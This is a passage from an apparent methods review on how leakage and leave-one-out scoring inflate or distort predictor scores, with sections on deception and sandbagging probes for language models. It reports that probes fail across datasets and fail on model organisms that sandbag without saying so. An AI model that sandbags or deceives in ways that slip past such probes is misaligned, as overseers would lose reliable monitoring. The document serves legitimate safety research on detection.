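| Boosted trees, all features | 0.572 | 0.363 | 0.209 |
| Ridge regression, source and query features | 0.401 | 0.379 | 0.022 |
| Ready-made relevance model, no fitting | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0 |
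| Fixed formula, no fitting | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0 |

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Ridge regression fits a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights. The full feature set includes relevance scores from two ready-made neural models, which are the computationally demanding part of the system.

The leak changed conclusions as well as numbers. When folds were split by record, simple word matching came within 0.04 of the full feature set, and the researchers write that they would have attributed most of the predictive power to features that need little compute. When folds were split by query, the gap was 0.16 and most of the useful signal came from the neural models. Citations for factual queries had also looked easier to predict than those for opinion queries, at 0.60 against 0.45. With separate queries in training and test, and three more engines, the figures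 were 0.36 and 0.30, a difference within the noise.

In another experiment, which closely resembles leave-one-context-out, the researchers left out each engine in turn and trained on the others. The average correlation was 0.600 when the left-out engine's queries stayed in the training data under other engines, and 0.318 when they were removed too. Removing them also shrinks the training set, which may account for part of the fall. The engine was new to the predictor in both cases, so leaving out the engine alone did not make the test independent. A deception corpus would have the same weakness if its ten scenarios all used the same hundred user questions, because leaving out one scenario would still leave its questions in the other nine.

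### Essays and news articles: moving to another corpus

Holding out a whole corpus removes more shared information than holding out a query, but it usually makes the task harder too. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict a language learner's proficiency level from a model's activations. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, and tested seven text-embedding models with five kinds of probe. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises an error in proportion to the square of its size in levels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the human ratings, and 0 means chance agreement.

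The activation probes averaged 0.587 on a random split and 0.379 when a whole corpus was left out, a fall of 35%, although the paper reports 37.9%. A baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' apparent advantage over this baseline shrank by about 70%, from 0.141 to 0.043.

One reason may be that the corpora differ in their mix of levels. In the Italian corpus, 775 of 806 essays are at the second or third level from the bottom, while in one of the English corpora only one of 488 essays is below the third. On a random split, a probe can therefore predict the level fairly well just by detecting that an essay is in Italian.

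Other things besides inflation affect the fall of 0.208. The random split's test set mixes corpora, while the stricter test scores one corpus at a time. Kappa tends to be lower when nearly everyone in the test set has a similar level, even if the probe's errors are no larger. Collins and colleagues separated this change of scoring from the change of folds. Leaving out a corpus often also means leaving out its language, which makes prediction harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. On the other hand, the Czech, German and Italian essays come from one project, so when one of the three was left out, the training data still included related corpora.

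Verma tested the same types of classifier on three increasingly different sets of news texts. The best linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.9995 on a random split of the fake-news corpus, 0.987 when training and test articles had different topic labels, and 0.562 on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements. Leaving out topics lowered AUROC by about 0.01, and changing the corpus lowered it by more than 0.4. The simple model of shared templates and labels predicts a small drop within the corpus and a large one outside it.

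Here too, part of the larger drop has other causes. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the news articles, and its labels come from fact-checks of single claims. Still, all three models Verma tested on LIAR were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement true, so what they had learned about the news corpus was of almost no use there.

The size of the drop also depends on the score. AUROC was 1.2 points lower on the split by topic than on the random split, but F1 was 18.4 points lower. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, so it depends on the threshold and on the base rate, which is the share of all articles that are fake. The base rate was 46% in the random split's test set and 12% in the topic split's. When Verma resampled the topic split's test set to restore the 46% share, F1 rose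 from 0.81 to 0.94. Average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, fell by 5.2 points. The scarcity of fakes probably explains some of that fall too, because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the base rate, though Verma treats average precision as unaffected by it.

A split that looks strict can also remove very little of the inflation. Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, and AUROC stayed at 0.999. The publishers' house styles had hardly changed over the period, so the classifier could still use them.

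### Lines of code: items with a common fate

Overlap between training and test data inflates a predictor's score more when the overlapping items have similar labels. Gurov (2026, *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*) followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 software projects to see which would survive. An early classifier that predicted whether a line would be deleted had an AUROC of 0.92. Gurov didn't believe this score, and found that lines from the same commit (a set of changes a programmer saves together) appeared in both the training and test data.

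The paper then compares splits using concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a predictor correctly orders by lifetime. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. For lines that programmers remove in bulk or along with their file, concordance within a project was 0.71 when each file went entirely to training or test, but 0.61 under a stricter evaluation. Splitting by file is not enough because one commit can add lines to several files, and a later commit can delete them all together.

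Moving from a split by file to a test on later code lowered concordance by 0.11 for removal of lines, but by only 0.05 to 0.06 for lines that programmers revise in small local edits. When a whole feature is deleted, all its lines go at once, so the predictor can learn from a line in the training data what happened to its neighbours in the test data. A local edit affects at most twenty lines of a file, so neighbours are less informative. Some of the loss may also be due to changes over time, which the predictor must handle when it is tested on later code.

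A random split of a behaviour corpus likewise leaks more information about the test labels when nearly all items in a scenario share a label than when deception depends on the details of each item.

### Why flexible predictors gain more

In the ranking audit, switching to folds over queries lowered the score of ridge regression by 0.022 and that of boosted trees by 0.209, although both used features of the source and the query. The boosted trees lost more because they can memorise more. The data had 1,145 query-source pairs, from 229 queries with five sources each. Bajemon and Rochet used 200 trees with up to 15 end points each, which gives as many as 3,000 adjustable values. With that many, the trees can identify a single source by an unusual combination of length and word statistics, and return the rank it had under another engine. Ridge regression applies the same weight per feature to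 every source, so it can't raise the rank of one source without also raising others that resemble it.

In the deepfake study, feature fusion has a similar advantage over score fusion, since it has a weight for every feature instead of one for each of four detectors. In the fake-news study, Verma compared the best linear classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model of about 66 million parameters. DistilBERT did slightly better on the random split, but when the topics changed it lost 12.9 points of average precision, while the linear classifier lost 5.2. Verma repeated the DistilBERT runs with five seeds, and all five scored below the linear classifier on the new topics.

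DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on held-back articles from the training topics but 0.26 on articles from new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake. It still ranked those articles fairly well, so a better threshold would have raised the F1 to 0.80, but choosing that threshold requires labels from the new topics.

Model flexibility doesn't explain all the differences. In the ranking audit, boosted trees lost half as much with the full set of features as with source features alone, probably because they had real information about relevance to rely on. Verma's logistic regression, also a linear model, lost 9.7 points of average precision, nearly twice as much as the best linear classifier. On LIAR, DistilBERT did no worse than the linear models. In the learner-essay study, the average fall across the seven embedding models and all tested layers was almost the same for linear regression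 (0.22) as for a neural classifier (0.24).

These exceptions make sense if we distinguish memorising individual sources from learning the habits of a corpus. Memorising takes many adjustable values, but a corpus-specific signal, such as a house style, may be a single direction in the data, which a linear predictor can learn easily. A linear probe on activations isn't very simple anyway. The embedding models supplied between 768 and 4,096 numbers per essay, compared with three for the baseline, whose score fell by only 0.11. The deception team therefore can't assume that a linear probe is safe, even if a more flexible predictor scores no higher than it does when one scenario is left out.

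### Baselines that need no fitting

In the ranking audit, the ready-made relevance model and the fixed formula get the same score under both kinds of fold, because neither learns from the training folds and both kinds of cross-validation eventually test on the same records. The test items therefore did not become harder, so the fall in the other rows must come from what the fitted predictors could learn in training.

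The relevance model is also a useful baseline for the fitted predictors. With folds over records, all of them beat its score of 0.393, even the one that wasn't given the query, but with folds over queries none did. Comparing the fitted predictors only with each other would not have revealed this, because the leak had raised all their scores.

An unfitted baseline's score may change when the test moves to a different corpus, and the change gives some idea of how much harder the new items are. Suppose the deception team asks a second language model, with no training on the team's data, to rate how likely each prompt is to lead to deception. In this invented case, the ratings have an AUROC of 0.65 on the team's own scenarios and 0.64 on another team's, while the probe falls from 0.78 to 0.56. Harder items are then unlikely to explain the probe's fall. If the ratings had also fallen to 0.55,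 the result would be ambiguous. The baseline has to be fixed before anyone sees the scores, because a team that rewrites the rating instructions until they work on its own scenarios has fitted them to those scenarios.

### Which leaks cost most, and the role of sample size

In the two surveys of leakage in tabular data, by Sharma and by Roth, its effect ranged from almost nothing for scaling to about 6 points of AUROC for label averages over tiny categories, with feature selection and model choice in between. By comparison, the gap between splits in Gurov's study was about 10 points of concordance, and the blind predictor in the ranking audit lost almost all of its apparent skill.

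The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The surveys average over many datasets, most of which had no particular problem, while researchers tend to write up audits that found one. The scores are also on different scales. But the surveys used mostly random splits, so they provide little evidence of how much scores are inflated when training and test data contain related groups.

Sample size affects the two kinds of leak differently. Leaks through a choice or an estimate shrink as the data grow, because each held-out label has less influence on the result. This is why Sharma's category averages leaked less in larger categories, and the choice of a layer works in the same way. For a useless probe scored on $n$ positive and $n$ negative items, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

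$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}$$

The standard deviation of a useless probe's AUROC is 0.058 with 50 items of each kind and 0.018 with 500. If the team tests 32 useless probes, one per layer, and their scores are independent, the best will score about two standard deviations above chance. That is an AUROC of about 0.62 with 100 items in all and 0.54 with 1,000. Similar scores at neighbouring layers would bring the best score closer to chance, while similar items within a scenario would raise it.

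Leaks through shared groups don't shrink in this way. Gurov trained on samples of about two million lines and still found the gap between splits. In the fake-news corpus, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.93 with 543 labelled articles and 0.98 with about 27,000. More articles from the same publishers only help it recognise those publishers more reliably.

The number of groups also limits how certain any result can be. Gurov tested whether fifteen features of a line affected its removal, using 349,510 lines from 120 projects. Nine of the features appeared significant only when the analysis treated lines as independent.

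## What happens to predictors of language-model behaviour outside the data they were fitted on?

Predictors of language-model behaviour also become less accurate when applied to another corpus, and some do no better than chance. In 2026 an independent researcher tested deception probes on three datasets of honest and deceptive responses published by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception. The researcher trained linear probes on each dataset for five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On held-out dialogues from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. On the other two datasets, the mean AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

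### Deception probes on a second dataset

The datasets differ in topic and format. The roleplaying dataset has 287 free-form dialogues in which a model speaks as a persona (203 deceptive), the insider-trading dataset has 171 dialogues (91 deceptive), and the sandbagging dataset has 932 multiple-choice answers (420 deceptive). Each probe was a logistic regression on activations averaged over the response, at a layer 27.5% of the way through the model. The researcher copied that depth from Apollo's work and kept it fixed, so the transfer results could not influence it. For the same-dataset scores, the researcher used five folds because a single split had given anything from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, and kept each dialogue within one fold.

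The mean AUROC of 0.468 is below 0.5 because of one pair of datasets. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so they ranked most deceptive answers below honest ones. These probes had learned something that carried over to sandbagging, but with the wrong sign. The other 25 tests averaged 0.52, with six below 0.5, so for most pairs of datasets the probes had learned little that carried over.

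Chance is unlikely to explain the five reversed scores, since their standard errors are at most 0.016. The way folds are built, which can push a leave-one-out score below chance, can't explain them, because the researcher fitted each probe on one whole dataset and scored it on another. However, the five scores are not independent, because all five models read the same 287 dialogues and the same 932 answers, so a quirk in those texts would affect every model.

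The cause is still unknown, but the researcher suspects the format, since free-form dialogue and multiple-choice answers look very different. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests something simpler than deception separates the two classes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* had reported a cross-dataset AUROC as low as 0.147, and attributed such scores to how the models represent deception, not to a poor choice of layer. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight behaviours, and AUROC fell the most for deception when the domain changed.

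Some of the small-model probes were mediocre even on their own dataset. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was 0.94 on roleplaying, just under the minimum the researcher had set in advance, and at least 0.99 on sandbagging. The mean across these two datasets and insider trading was at most 0.91, so AUROC on insider trading must have been about 0.8 or less.

These results do not refute Apollo's. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the researcher reproduced nine of the published values exactly from the scores Apollo released. Those AUROCs also measured transfer, because Apollo trained its main probe on short factual statements that the model had been told to treat honestly or dishonestly, then applied it to the deception datasets. The two tests differ in training data, model size and who wrote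 the text. The small models read the 70-billion-parameter model's responses instead of writing their own, so their probes could detect only what a small model represents about another model's lie. The researcher proposes running every cross-dataset pair on the large model next. In both tests the probes used the response as well as the prompt, so they detect deception rather than forecast it.

### Text that gives the behaviour away

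A probe can do well on its own dataset by detecting text that names the behaviour, such as a system prompt telling the model to underperform or a statement in the model's reasoning that it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much such text contributes in three settings: sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out this text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely do the same filtering when they evaluate monitors of a model's output.

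The paper also tests the probes on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. These models showed the behaviour without ever mentioning it. For bias, the probes scored 0.58 on them, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, they scored 0.51 compared with 0.89, losing almost all their predictive power.

Text of this kind is an example of a corpus-specific signal, and leaving out one scenario doesn't remove it if the whole corpus relies on such instructions. A predictor that forecasts sandbagging from an order to sandbag will usually be right, and it will be useful wherever such orders occur. But it will fail on a corpus in which models sandbag without being told to, which is the case people worry about most.

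Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of the text. Filtering may remove activations that represent the model's plan, along with the words for it. A model trained to sandbag may represent sandbagging differently from a model instructed to do it. Missing text also can't explain the reversed rankings on the sandbagging dataset. A probe that loses its only cue should fall to 0.5, and a fall to 0.2 requires a cue that appears in both datasets but goes with opposite labels.

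### Forecasts from one run of a reasoning model

Levy and colleagues forecast a model's behaviour in future runs. Each of their forecasters starts as a copy of the target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and learns to predict a number from one complete run (the prompt, the reasoning and the answer). One forecaster predicts rerun consistency, the chance that another run on the same prompt will give the same answer. The other predicts counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much that chance would fall if a given part of the prompt were missing. The labels come from ten runs of the target model on each version of the prompt, so they don't depend on a judge's opinion.

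The table gives rank correlations on a dataset that the forecaster had not seen, before and after the researchers fine-tuned it on that dataset. TreeCut contains maths problems, and RuleTaker contains logic puzzles.

| Left-out dataset | Sensitivity, before | Sensitivity, after | Consistency, before | Consistency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.005 | 0.438 |
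| TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

Without fine-tuning, forecasts of counterfactual sensitivity carry over moderately well, but forecasts of consistency hardly carry over at all. One possible reason is that sensitivity depends more on the prompt. In a separate experiment on all three datasets together, a forecaster that saw only the prompt scored 0.567 on sensitivity and 0.348 on consistency, compared with 0.723 and 0.568 for the full version. Forecasting sensitivity mostly involves judging which sentences matter to a question, and this may work in much the same way for a logic puzzle and a maths problem.

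For RuleTaker, fine-tuning raised the consistency score from almost zero to 0.438. The runs evidently contained useful information, but training on the other two datasets had not enabled the forecaster to use it. Even before fine-tuning, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.238, so the forecasts contained some information.

FEVEROUS also allows a rough comparison between a new part of a known dataset and a new dataset. Forecasters fitted on the other parts of FEVEROUS scored 0.565 for sensitivity and 0.311 for consistency on its numerical part, with no fine-tuning. Forecasters fitted on maths and logic scored 0.368 and 0.242 on FEVEROUS. The test items differ, so the change of dataset may not explain all of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same runs with no fitting, scored 0.463 and 0.173 on the numerical part. Its sensitivity score is higher than that of the forecasters fitted on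 maths and logic, so a team with no labels from the new dataset might do better to use a strong language model.

These tests used new items, templates and sources, but kept the same target model and labelling method. Levy and colleagues had only three datasets, so they don't claim to know how well the forecasters would do on very different tasks.

### A correlation that turns negative in a new domain

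In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2027) come close to scoring one predictor under both schemes. They predict how much a model gains from best-of-N sampling, in which the model drafts many answers (64 in their main tests) and a separate reward model picks one. The gain is the accuracy of the picked answers minus the average accuracy of the drafts. Each case, or configuration, pairs a model that has had one kind of post-training with one kind of task. Their predictor is a ridge regression on statistics of the drafts, such as how often they agree and how much their lengths vary.

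An earlier version with 18 features reached a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured gains in a test that left out, in turn, each group of configurations with the same base model and domain. Holding out all programming configurations at once gave a correlation of −0.56 on those configurations. The correlation pooled over all held-out predictions in the same analysis was +0.72, which on its own would not reveal the failure in programming.

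Leaving out one group at a time keeps plenty of related data in the training set. If the group is one model's programming configurations, the training set still includes other models' programming configurations, all of which answered the same 200 programming problems. Holding out the whole domain removes those problems and the only examples of how the features behave in programming. One feature, agreement between drafts, measures something different there. Two maths drafts agree if they give the same answer, but two programs count as agreeing if they have the same function names and arguments, even though they may do different things. The predictor therefore learns from maths how agreement relates to the gain, then applies that relationship to a measure that is much weaker evidence that two answers are the same.

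The two tests are not perfectly matched, because the 0.87 comes from 32 configurations, 23 in maths and 9 in programming, while the analysis behind the other two figures also included reasoning tasks. The −0.56 has a 95% interval of ±0.33, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

The current version of the predictor has four features and scores 0.90 on 56 configurations, again with one group left out at a time. Zhang and Li give no score for it with all of programming held out. When they fitted it on one set of maths problems and applied it unchanged to another, it scored 0.79, but the reward model was the same for both sets. On fresh answers to programming problems already in its training pool, it scored only 0.35. A simple baseline, the average entropy of the answers (a measure of how scattered they are), scored 0.889 on 50 configurations, compared with 0.890 for the four features together.

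The other near match is Zhou and colleagues' text-embedding predictor, which kept some skill on new tasks but none on new benchmarks. Most of the remaining evidence comes from separate studies that used different predictors, behaviours and scores, which confounds any comparison between leaving out a context and changing the corpus.

### Unseen games and unseen agents

A test that leaves out contexts doesn't always overstate a predictor's accuracy. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, built a system that alters text games to elicit six behaviours from language models: cooperation, exploitation of loopholes, deception, covert coordination, betrayal and sabotage. They then tried to predict from a game's instructions whether a given model would attempt the targeted behaviour. They fitted their predictors on 64 games and tested them on 16 others, keeping all variants of a game on the same side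 of the split. They chose settings using separate validation games.

They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the model attempted the behaviour, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate forecast for every test episode is the share of training episodes in which models attempted that behaviour.

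| Predictor | Average Brier score | Behaviours on which it beat the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the behaviour | 0.214 | – |
| Linear predictor on 512 text features | 0.236 | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, only an output layer fitted | 0.258 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.268 | 1 of 6 |
| Kimi K3, prompted with 4 examples | 0.234 | 2 of 6 |
| Kimi K3, prompted with 8 examples | 0.225 | 3 of 6 |
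| Kimi K3, prompted with 16 examples | 0.197 | 3 of 6 |

All three fitted predictors scored worse than the base rate, and the two built on a language model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. More flexible predictors had worse average scores. Like R-squared, the Brier score penalises forecasts that are too high, too low or too confident, so a predictor can rank episodes fairly well and still score worse than the base rate. These scores therefore don't mean that the predictors ranked the episodes in reverse.

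Only Kimi K3, a large language model that was given examples in its prompt and not fitted, beat the base rate on average, and only with 16 examples. Gu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that behaviour can be forecast from a game's rules. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for Kimi K3's score (0.150 to 0.246) includes the base rate's 0.214, and because its advantage comes mostly from cooperation and deception. On the other four behaviours, its Brier score was on average 0.028 worse than the base rate's, although it did slightly better on sabotage.

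The test games were new to the predictors, but the same system had altered them, the same five models played them, and the same judge labelled the episodes under the same six rubrics as in training. The predictors therefore failed on new contexts within a familiar corpus, which is an easier test than a separate corpus. With only 64 training games, they may have had too few contexts to learn from.

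Some labelled examples of the new target's behaviour may help. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) fits predictors on data from a tournament between 13 agents built on frontier language models, then applies them to agents from a hackathon, using a few labelled games from each new agent. The predictors forecast how an agent will respond to an offer and what it will propose. The most successful ones add features that a language model extracts from the interaction. In negotiation games, the best of these beat a predictor with only game and text features by 4.9 points of AUROC, and a frontier model asked directly for a forecast by 6.7 points.

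The frontier model was especially bad at forecasting amounts. In bargaining games, its median R-squared was negative even with 16 observed games, which is worse than always forecasting the average offer. The study tested new agents on kinds of game that were not new. Because each new agent supplied labelled games, the scores measure adaptation to a target and cannot show how a frozen predictor would do.

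### Predictors that transfer at least in part

The forecasts in *Context--Answer Metamodels* remain fairly good on prompts from new sources. One of the paper's predictors forecasts how much a target model's activations will vary across repeated answers to the same prompt. It was trained only on prompts from the LMSYS chats. The rank correlation between forecast and observed variation was 0.83 on new LMSYS prompts. It was 0.61 on WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviours, and 0.68 on IFEval, a set of prompts that test whether models follow instructions. The forecasts were too high on all three sets, by about 50% on LMSYS and IFEval and almost 100% on WeirdChat.

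The target model and layer stayed the same, while the prompts and their sources changed. It probably helped that the training data had up to 500,000 prompts, presumably written by a great many users, so no single set of templates could dominate as it can in ten scenarios written by one team. It probably also helped that the predicted quantity was an activation, which needs no judge and so can't reflect a judge's habits.

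With fewer training prompts, a linear predictor of the average activation beat the more flexible predictors on all three sets, but with more prompts the flexible ones overtook it on all three. Flexible predictors therefore aren't necessarily worse on a new corpus if they have enough varied training data.

*Context--Answer Metamodels* tests only its activation forecasts on a corpus separate from the one used to fit them. It refits the probes that predict behaviours such as self-harm and deception on part of WeirdChat, then tests them on other WeirdChat prompts. Probes that used the forecast activations beat probes that used the prompt's own activations in all four groups of behaviour, though by a small margin in some. A language model labelled the answers for both training and testing.

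The choice of features also affects transfer. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares probes that estimate a model's uncertainty to detect hallucinations, which are confident but false statements. Raw hidden states and attention features are hard to beat on data like the training data, but structured and compressed features are more robust on shifted data. A team that chose its features by in-domain scores could therefore easily choose the less robust ones. Under the simple model of templates and labels, this difference may be because thousands of raw activations give a probe more directions in which to pick up a corpus-specific signal than a compressed set of features does.

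Srey and colleagues also trained probes on benchmarks and applied them to open-ended factual answers, where the probes kept some of their ability to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. They performed about as well as probes trained on a small number of labels from the new setting. The researchers recommend the benchmark-trained probes as a starting point for further adaptation.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (ICML 2025), Huang and colleagues predict whether a model's answer will be correct, using internal variables that play a causal role in producing the answer. These predictors did well on familiar inputs, and on inputs from a different distribution they beat predictors that ignored causal roles. A mechanism should matter wherever the model uses it, whereas a feature may correlate with correctness in only one corpus.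 However, someone must first identify the mechanism for each task, which is much harder for deception than for manipulating symbols.

### Predicting what an edit to the prompt will do

The widest transfer comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme. They built a pipeline called CHIVE, which searches for unexpected behaviour in a target model's responses, edits the prompt, and reruns the model to test which edits change the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

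Each such experiment provides a yes/no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. The researchers excluded edits with effects in between, which makes the task somewhat easier than it would be in practice. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to answer these questions about themselves after reading one of their own transcripts. Most of the training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

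They tested the models on three kinds of new data, each further from the training set:

| Test data | New | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Other WildChat cases | The individual cases | Source of prompts, pipeline, form of question |
| Transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour | Source of prompts | Pipeline, form of question |
| Questions with a planted hint | Source of prompts, way of choosing the edit, labelling rule | The target model |

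A planted hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model has to say whether its answer would change without the remark. The training data contained no questions aimed at this task, and part of the test used hints written by other researchers. Among the tests in this section that forecast behaviour, this one comes closest to testing a frozen predictor on a disjoint corpus.

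Both trained models did much better than their untrained versions on all three kinds of data, but not clearly better than Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and read only the transcript. Their AUROCs were within 0.03 of Opus's on the WildChat and PETRI cases, and approached or matched it on the hints.

The skill may have transferred because the models learned how language models in general react to edits, a regularity that would also hold in other corpora. In a further experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so this success doesn't depend on a model having special access to its own internal state.

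The variety of the training data may also have helped. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. CHIVE's training data cover thousands of behaviours with many causes. But variety did not help with every task. When the researchers trained the models to explain their behaviour in writing, the larger model's accuracy at recognising a hint's influence rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while the smaller model's did not improve.

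In CHIVE, the researchers also gave a language model three tools that read the target model's activations, and none of them improved its forecasts over reading the transcript alone. The tools' output almost always described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed both already. One tool's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A linear probe fitted to labels is a different kind of tool and might extract something that these miss. In their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims that rest on such tools as suggestive evidence only.

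## How can leave-one-out scoring itself push a score above or below chance?

Leave-one-out testing can push a score far from chance even when the features contain no information. Removing a high label lowers the average of the training labels, and removing a low one raises it. This shift affects the score if researchers rank the forecasts from all rounds together.

### The fold arithmetic

Suppose $n$ items have labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with average $\bar{y}$. The labels add up to $n\bar{y}$, so without item $i$ the average of the rest is

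$$\bar{y}_{-i} = \frac{n\bar{y} - y_i}{n-1}$$

Only $y_i$ changes from round to round, and it is subtracted, so the training average falls linearly as the held-out label rises. The correlation between the two is exactly −1. This is true of any dataset whose labels aren't all the same, regardless of its size or the predictor.

*Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias of some prediction model performance measures* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 20 observations, 5 of which are events (the positive class). Leaving out an event leaves 4 events among 19 observations, or 21.1%. Leaving out a non-event leaves 5 among 19, or 26.3%. A predictor that ignores the features and forecasts the event rate in its training data would give every event a lower forecast than every non-event, so its AUROC would be 0.

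Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested a dummy predictor that outputs the negative of the training average. It had a perfect AUROC of 1 on random labels, but it would be useless in practice because, once fitted, it gives every new item the same forecast. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, had described the same effect in research on gene activity.

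Leaving out more items at a time weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In simulations by Austin and colleagues with 250 to 300 items, the dummy's average AUROC fell from 1 with one item left out to 0.55 with 100 left out. With four items left out, it was 0.76 when the classes were equally common and 0.88 when one class made up only 10% of the items.

### Ordinary predictors on small datasets

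Many ordinary predictors forecast something close to the training average when the features carry little information. They then score too low, because they behave like the dummy predictor with its sign reversed. Austin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to random features and random labels, and its leave-one-out AUROC averaged 0.23 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method stayed closer to chance, at 0.48.

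The score depends heavily on the penalty on large weights. In the same kind of simulation, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0 under the strongest penalties and 0.48 under the weakest. With 250 items, leaving out a positive instead of a negative lowers the training average by only 0.4 percentage points. But AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so this shift determines the ranking if a strong penalty has made the forecasts otherwise vary by less than that.

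This can mislead researchers comparing methods. Geroldinger and colleagues predicted diabetes in 198 people from gender and waist-to-hip ratio. Under leave-one-out, ridge regression had an AUROC of 0.468 and ordinary logistic regression 0.54, so ridge seemed worse than guessing. The other resampling methods they tried gave similar AUROCs for both. For the same reason, researchers who tune the penalty by leave-one-out AUROC tend to choose too weak a penalty, as Austin and colleagues found with data on the side effects of a cancer treatment. A weakly penalised probe can fit the quirks of its corpus more closely, so it may also perform worse elsewhere.

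On real data, the size of the effect depends on how strong the signal is. Austin and colleagues took 49 public datasets, cut each to 50 items, and compared leave-one-out with a corrected version. The median AUROC was 0.74 without the correction and 0.81 with it. The uncorrected AUROC was 0 on several datasets, but the corrected AUROC was never below 0.4. The correction made little difference when a predictor was nearly perfect. In four published medical analyses, it raised AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021.

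The bias also depends on the number of features. In *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) simulated datasets of 30 items with no signal. Leave-one-out scores for ridge regression had a marked downward bias with 10 features and none with 1,000. A probe on thousands of activations may therefore be less affected than a predictor built on a few text statistics, unless the probe's penalty is strong enough to pull its forecasts close together.

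### From items to contexts

The same arithmetic applies to leaving out a whole context. In an invented example, a corpus has four contexts of 100 items each, and the target model deceives on 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the items in them, respectively. The predictor has learned nothing from the features, so for each left-out context it forecasts the base rate of the other three.

| Left-out context | Its base rate | Forecast for all its items |
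|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.233 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.200 |

The context with the least deception gets the highest forecast. The pooled AUROC compares each of the 100 deceptive items with each of the 300 honest ones, across all contexts, which gives 30,000 pairs. The deceptive item has the higher forecast in 6,500 pairs and the lower one in 16,500. The other 7,000 pairs come from within one context and are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,500 + 3,500)/30,000, or 0.33. Within each context the AUROC is 0.5, the right score for a predictor with no information.

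A team that saw only the 0.33 might conclude that the probe works backwards, reverse its sign and report 0.67. On a new corpus, though, the reversed predictor would give every item the same forecast and score 0.5, which is chance.

Leaving out a context shifts the training base rate much more than leaving out an item does. In this example the forecasts vary by 10 percentage points, but they would vary by only about a quarter of a point if each fold left out one of the 400 items. With $K$ contexts of equal size, the training base rate shifts by the left-out context's distance from the overall average, divided by $K-1$. Adding contexts therefore reduces the shift, but adding items to each context does not.

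A wider spread of base rates makes the pooled score worse. In the ten scenarios with base rates of 90% or 10%, a predictor can reach an AUROC of 0.90 on a random split just by recognising the scenario. Under leave-one-context-out, a predictor that returns the training base rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.10 on the same scenarios.

### Pooled and within-context scores

A pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two others. *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of language models' attempts at reasoning problems, writes it as

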